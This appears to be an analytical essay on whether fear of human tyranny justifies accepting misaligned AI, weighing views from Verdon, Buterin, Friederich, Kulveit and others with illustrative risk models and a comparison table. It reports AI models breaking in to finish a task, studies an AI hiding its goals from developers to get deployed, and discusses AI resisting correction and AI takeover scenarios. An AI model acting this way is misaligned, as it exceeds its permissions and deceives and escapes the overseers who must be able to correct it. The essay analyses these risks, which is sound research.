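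People may also value control for what it makes possible. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes agency as the capacity that lets people choose and pursue everything else they value. If he is right, even a large v can't outweigh the loss of agency, because people could no longer decide what v should measure.

The formula doesn't account separately for the rights of people alive now. If a failed handover killed everyone, a 5% risk would mean about 400 million expected deaths, but with a high enough v, the happiness of beings who don't exist yet could outweigh those deaths. Many people think nobody has the right to make that trade without the consent of those who might die.

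Counting only living people doesn't settle the question either. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose from an early launch of superintelligence than young and comfortable people, so an 80-year-old might reasonably want a gamble that her granddaughter would refuse. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom told readers of an online version that he had set aside the analysis of risks to humanity's whole future and might never finish it.

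Some moral views don't add up value. Someone who holds an equivalence view of extinction would count the deaths and the fear but not the lost galaxies, and so would ignore most of what v measures. Someone who believes in strict duties might hold that governments are trustees for their citizens and may not give away the authority lent to them. For that person, a low value of a would make a handover safer without making it permissible, and they would first ask whether the people affected had agreed to it.

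## Is fear of human tyranny a good reason to accept misaligned AI?

A government can't act as a trustee for its citizens once a tyrant has captured it, and some people fear this more than anything an AI might do by itself. Taken far enough, the fear becomes a reason to tolerate misaligned AI, since a machine with strange goals might seem better than a dictator with an obedient one. None of the prominent people discussed below goes quite that far. They make three different claims, which are easy to blend into one:

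- A tyrant would be worse than a misaligned AI.
- Measures against misaligned AI would create the tyrant.
- Aligned AI is itself the danger, because it gives enormous power to whoever commands it.

The three claims have different practical consequences. Ranking tyrants against AIs matters only to someone who has to choose between them. The worry about safety measures is a reason to oppose some laws and prefer others. The worry about aligned AI is a reason to build a different kind of AI. Someone could hold all three and still want to prevent misaligned AI as much as anyone else.

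### Who gives this reason?

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and entrepreneur, comes closest. Under the name Beff Jezos, he founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In July 2026, he told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold that if people who fear AI got their way, they would set up a world government and merge the leading laboratories into it. He thinks its AI would understand people well enough to manufacture their consent to anything, and democracy would become an illusion. "I would rather die than let that outcome happen," he said, or else move to Mars.

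Verdon was talking about giving up his own life, which is very different from giving up everyone's. He also doesn't think he is choosing between a tyrant and a hostile machine, because he believes that worriers project human greed onto systems with almost no interest in their own survival. The break-ins by Anthropic's models are a reason to doubt this, since those models did real harm just by trying to finish a task. Verdon does accept that machines may succeed us, but his reasons are evolutionary and don't depend on the threat of tyranny. He thinks everything alive competes to persist, people who refuse to change will die out, and a mind's moral standing shouldn't depend on what it is made of.

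Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, fears both misaligned AI and human tyranny. In 2024 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%. He had lowered it from 10% partly because progress seemed to have slowed, a reason that looks weaker now. But he was also deeply scared of the obvious remedy, giving one organisation all the power over AI, because he thought it would create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape".

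Buterin, who comes from Russia, described how police there let a protest go ahead, use cameras and facial recognition to identify the participants, and knock on their doors days or weeks later. He also quoted the investor Peter Thiel's slogan that AI is the technology of centralisation and crypto the technology of decentralisation, and saw some truth in it. The slogan is about AI centralising power. It doesn't compare a tyrant with a misaligned AI, and Buterin didn't use it to make that comparison.

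Wiblin suspected that distrust of authority drives much of the dispute about AI risk, even when people seem to be arguing about technical questions. Someone who sees a central authority as the greatest danger will dislike any argument that seems to call for one. Wiblin ranked rogue AI first among his own worries, with AI-enabled totalitarianism not far behind, and thought that growing up under a fairly benevolent Australian government had made him more trusting. Buterin replied that libertarians aren't the only ones who distrust authority, because governments also distrust one another. People who could accept their own government dominating the world might feel differently if the dominant government were picked at random from the major ones.

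Critch's 2024 account of successionism gives some idea of how common the motive is. From talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He lists six attitudes that can lead people there:

- selfishness or loyalty to a tribe
- short-sightedness
- hatred of humanity
- willingness to sacrifice humanity for a transhuman future
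- romantic attachment to AI
- a belief that AI systems are our children

Fear of tyranny isn't among the six motives Critch lists. The closest is hatred of humanity, which Critch thinks can come from anger at what dominant leaders did to past cultures. But someone who fears tyranny wants to prevent future oppression rather than punish people for past oppression. Critch offers the six only as examples, so the omission is weak evidence that the motive is rare.

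The claim that a tyrant would be worse belongs mainly to Davidson, who compared how bad the two takeovers would be if they happened.

### Would controlling AI create the tyrant?

Hsu set out the reasoning behind Verdon's scenario. If everyone else stopped building AI and Singapore carried on, Singapore would win, so the controls would have to cover the whole world, and only a world government could enforce them. Whoever ran that government would decide what AI anyone could build, and could then control everybody else. Verdon added that such a government would have to watch every computer and everyone tinkering in a basement, and outlaw whole branches of knowledge.

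Verdon expects the wrong people to end up in charge, because concentrated power attracts those who want it most. He thinks they would persuade everyone else that giving up money and rights was the moral thing to do. He called Amodei a good person but warned that someone less honest could take over his company and gain control of the most powerful tool in the world.

This argument is close to Caplan's warning about world government and has the same weak step, from worldwide controls to a single government. Countries can inspect one another's data centres for some years without merging. The argument works better against a permanent ban on all advanced AI than against audits, public reporting or an agreement among a few large companies, none of which requires searching private homes.

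Verdon also objects that control reduces variety, because free markets try many ideas at once and discover things that no central planner would. Hsu suggested that people worried about AI would also want as much variety as possible, apart from the small chance of something going very badly wrong for humans. Verdon replied that you can't remove the extreme failures without losing the extreme successes too. That may be true of companies, where a failed experiment costs its investors money and everyone else learns from it, but nobody would learn from an experiment that killed everyone. Verdon seems to accept this elsewhere, when he warns that a stagnant civilisation might lack the technology to stop an asteroid.

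His remedy is to spread AI as widely as possible. He told Hsu that "the greatest danger" is a large gap in AI power, which would let one company or country control the others. Buterin understands the appeal of this but told Wiblin that a balance among many AIs could easily be unstable.

Suppose that one company's AI has an ability of 1.1 and a rival's has an ability of 1. If each grows at a rate proportional to its ability, the leader stays 10% ahead forever. If each improvement also speeds up the next one, so that each AI grows at a rate proportional to the square of its ability, then its ability at time *t* is x₀/(1 − x₀t), where x₀ is its starting ability. At *t* = 0.5 the leader is 22% ahead, and at *t* = 0.9 it has reached 110 while the rival has reached only 10. With the first kind of growth, open models and many competitors could prevent both a tyrant and a single dominant AI. With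 the second, a small lead at a critical moment would decide the outcome, and spreading AI beforehand would help only if the followers could keep copying the leader.

Buterin's fear of concentrated power leads him to criticise some of the people trying hardest to prevent misaligned AI, but he doesn't accept misaligned AI himself. In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander defended what he calls "plan C". Companies that take alignment seriously would race ahead, pause together just before AI became extremely dangerous, and use their lead to make one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up.

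Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this is equivalent to an openly nationalist race, since both plans assume that "we" are the good guys and must get there first. He prefers a moral rule that Alexander used to defend, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he expects several laboratories following plan C to see one another as threats, leading to an arms race. He also fears that a narrow coalition of executives and officials would end up governing AI. His alternative combines public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

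The reply is a strong objection to a plan that needs everyone to trust one company's good intentions. But people who want to cause mass death can also use public models, and defences against a new virus may arrive long after the virus does. Buterin claims only medium confidence in any of it.

Buterin is also willing to slow down. He debated Verdon on a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which first aired the episode in March 2026. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes Buterin's approach, called d/acc, as accelerating more carefully to avoid both concentration of power and loss of control. Coinlive reported that Buterin said reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than in four, and that a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay would be unacceptable. He wasn't sure that humanity could choose the eight-year path.

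How much weight to give the fear that safety measures will lead to tyranny depends on how likely misalignment is. Wiblin said that if the chance of rogue AI were one in 1,000, the benefits of speed would far outweigh it, and that if it were one in two, carrying on would be crazy. He and Buterin both put it near 10%, which Wiblin called an almost maximally inconvenient number. Buterin compared it to Covid, which was bad enough to demand a response but mild enough that people fought over what the response should be. Many people who argue from tyranny probably also think that misalignment is unlikely. If so, their conclusion depends largely on that low estimate, and the fear of tyrants wouldn't persuade someone who thought the danger was one in two.

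### Is obedient AI itself the danger?

The philosopher Simon Friederich has argued that intent-aligned AGI, which tries to do what its operators want, would eventually lead to catastrophe. It would give its operators far more power than any weapon or surveillance system does today. Even if the first operators are kind, they may change, or others may replace them. Friederich thinks someone would almost certainly abuse this power in the end, which could mean human extinction or a permanent dystopia.

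He borrows Bostrom's distinction between transition risks, which people face once while moving from one situation to another, and state risks, which last as long as the situation does. Misaligned AI is mainly a transition risk, because it mostly goes away once developers learn to make AI obey. Obedient AI is mainly a state risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the transition carries a single 20% risk of ruin, while a world with obedient AI carries a 0.5% risk every year. After 45 years, the cumulative risk in that world exceeds 20%.

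The answer then depends on whether the yearly risk falls. If it halved every twenty years, the total would never exceed about 14%, however long people waited. Davidson expects something like this because he thinks AI could eventually guard the balance of power better than people do. Friederich doubts that human institutions could reduce the risk this way while AI still obeys its operators. A law might reserve the strongest systems for elected leaders and limit how they use them, but the AI would still obey a leader who ignored those limits.

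He proposes building AGI that no individual can command. He compares it to a constitutional court, a university system with its own norms of academic freedom, and an energy network that everyone relies on. The AI would respect human rights, help meet people's needs, and resist anyone who tried to take it over. It would need some goals of its own to do this, and training might also give it a few odd but harmless preferences, such as liking certain kinds of art or not wanting people to crowd into big cities.

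Friederich calls this AI "unaligned" because it wouldn't always do what its operators want. He reserves the term "catastrophically misaligned" for AI whose goals are disastrous for people, which he regards as possibly the largest global risk of the next few decades. He wants to avoid both that and human tyranny, and after writing the paper he came to think that society may have to slow AGI development radically.

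He also suggests that developers who don't insist on obedience might find it easier to learn what their AI wants. A system that expects developers to deploy it only if it seems perfectly obedient has a reason to hide any other goals. Friederich compares this to a finding that children in punitive schools lie more. The idea might work for harmless goals, which a system could safely admit. It wouldn't work for the goals that matter most. An AI that wanted to get rid of its developers could work out that they would still refuse to deploy it, so it would still have a reason to lie.

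The harder problem is that an ASI built to protect democracy would also resist correction by its own designers. Friederich's plan therefore lowers the risk from tyrants but makes any design mistake much more serious.

### The best case for accepting misaligned AI

The argument is most persuasive when it combines all three claims. Many of the techniques that stop an AI from taking over also make it obedient. An obedient AI could let a ruler govern without depending on soldiers and officials, perhaps permanently, and the people who fight hardest for that position tend to be worse than the average person. Some of them would be cruel, whereas most misaligned AIs would be indifferent and leave the universe empty or wasted. Better alignment would therefore replace some empty futures with hellish ones, and someone who cares above all about preventing extreme suffering might not want that.

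One commenter on *O(“AGI Safety”)>O(“Stop Tyrants”)*, a forum post arguing that making AI safe is at least as hard as preventing tyranny, disputed this ranking, noting that dictators rule through other people and lose their power if they kill everyone. The commenter thought that a superintelligence limited to a dictator's power, and dependent on humans for nearly everything it wanted, would be among the best few percent of outcomes. But a dictator with robot factories may not need living subjects either, so this reassurance applies mainly to dictators who still depend on people.

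Even someone who thinks tyranny is far worse than an AI failure has more than two options. The table uses the invented risks from the earlier alignment example, in which an obedient AI has a 2% chance of ruining the future and a tyrant with such an AI has a 10% chance. It adds an AI that follows ordinary instructions but refuses to help anyone seize power. The last three columns add up the two risks, counting tyranny as just as bad as an AI failure, twice as bad, or ten times as bad.

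| Kind of AI | Risk of AI failure | Risk of tyranny | Loss if equally bad | Loss if tyranny is twice as bad | Loss if tyranny is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 2% | 10% | 12 | 22 | 102 |
| Misaligned | 40% | 5% | 45 | 50 | 90 |
| Refuses power grabs | 5% | 4% | 9 | 13 | 45 |

Someone who thinks tyranny is ten times as bad should prefer the misaligned AI to the obedient one, as the argument claims, but should prefer an AI that refuses power grabs to either. The refusing AI's advantage over the obedient AI grows as tyranny gets worse. Its judgment might be poor, but even with a 25% risk of failure it would still be the best choice if tyranny were ten times as bad. If tyranny were only twice as bad, the obedient AI would be better. The misaligned AI is the better choice only if the refusing AI would fail more than half the time, and an AI that failed that often would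 effectively be misaligned too.

A fear of tyrants is therefore a good reason to want AI that would refuse to obey them, if somebody will build it. *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a forum post prompted by Buterin's interview, is pessimistic about that because the people who run AI projects like power and will want systems that follow their instructions. It describes three ways to survive, none of which involves accepting misaligned AI: put obedient AI in trustworthy hands, release an AI with good values and hope they are exactly right, or persuade everyone to stop. The writer thinks the first is the least hopeless, but admits that if a democracy controlled such AI, one failure would be enough to ruin the plan.

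### A misaligned AI could bring the tyrant anyway

The argument also assumes that misaligned AI would keep tyrants out of power. But Russia's police needed only cameras and facial recognition software to find protesters, and that software has no goals to be misaligned. More advanced systems with bad goals might be just as useful to a dictator for a while. An AI whose goal was high scores would work hard for a secret police chief as long as he graded it, and that goal would matter only once it could get high scores without him.

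Accepting misaligned AI to avoid a human tyrant could lead to both tyranny and an AI takeover. Friederich describes a dictator who gives his AI so much independence that he can't take the power back. People would then live through the tyranny first and the AI takeover afterwards.

### Could the fear be an excuse?

Kulveit, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers a psychological explanation of successionism in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, and nearly all of them want to see themselves as good. Kulveit thinks this tension makes them receptive to any story in which replacing humanity is heroic, desirable or inevitable. He says such stories can draw on ideas such as contempt for human cruelty, the view that AI systems are our children, and claims about the direction of history. He believes these ideologies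 are false and give moral cover to something evil.

Fear of tyranny isn't among his materials either, but it would fit the pattern well. A developer with this fear could see his work as saving the world from a dictator. That makes the fear convenient, which is a reason to check it carefully but not evidence that it is unfounded.

One commenter on Kulveit's post thought it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and said that someone could write a very similar post about AI safety. Kulveit does set aside whether the ideas he discusses are true and asks only why they spread, so his post leaves the arguments for them unanswered. He replied that he had some of the same concerns about how ideas about doom spread. Another commenter strongly disagreed with the criticism and called the post a brilliant analysis of how people come to want humanity replaced.

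People's actions are a fairer guide to their motives. Someone who mainly feared tyranny would want outside audits of AI systems for hidden loyalties, several suppliers of military AI, and systems that refuse illegal orders. If people cite tyranny only when opposing limits on AI and show no interest in these protections, others have reason to doubt that it is their real motive.

### Where the AI companies stood in late 2026

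The November 2026 dispute about handing decisions to AI was mostly about competence. The Anthropic employees in Mills's report for Axios argued that an AI that prevents disasters better than people do should be allowed to decide, an argument that assumes the AI is trustworthy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thought the Axios framing uncharitable because everyone who uses an AI agent already lets it make some decisions. He found that Amodei's denial matched Amodei's earlier public statements.

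Other people in the field also rejected a handover. The alignment researcher Jan Leike disavowed the "silent consensus" that Ball had described. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by monitoring AI systems and keeping aligned ones ahead of misaligned ones. He thinks the current path would quickly lead to a loss of control, and that avoiding this would require a limit on the speed of progress, which he doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz concluded that the companies have no real plan, and that every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

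Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman stated on 30 November that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their position rules out choosing an AI ruler to escape a human one, but it leaves open which humans would have control.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude counts a global takeover among the worst outcomes, whether by AI systems or by people, including Anthropic. Claude may openly refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or escape from them. Claude would then be roughly the refusing AI in the table, with a limit on how far its refusal can go. A tyrant could still retrain such a system or replace it with a more obedient one, so the protection depends on whether other people notice the refusal in time and can act on it.
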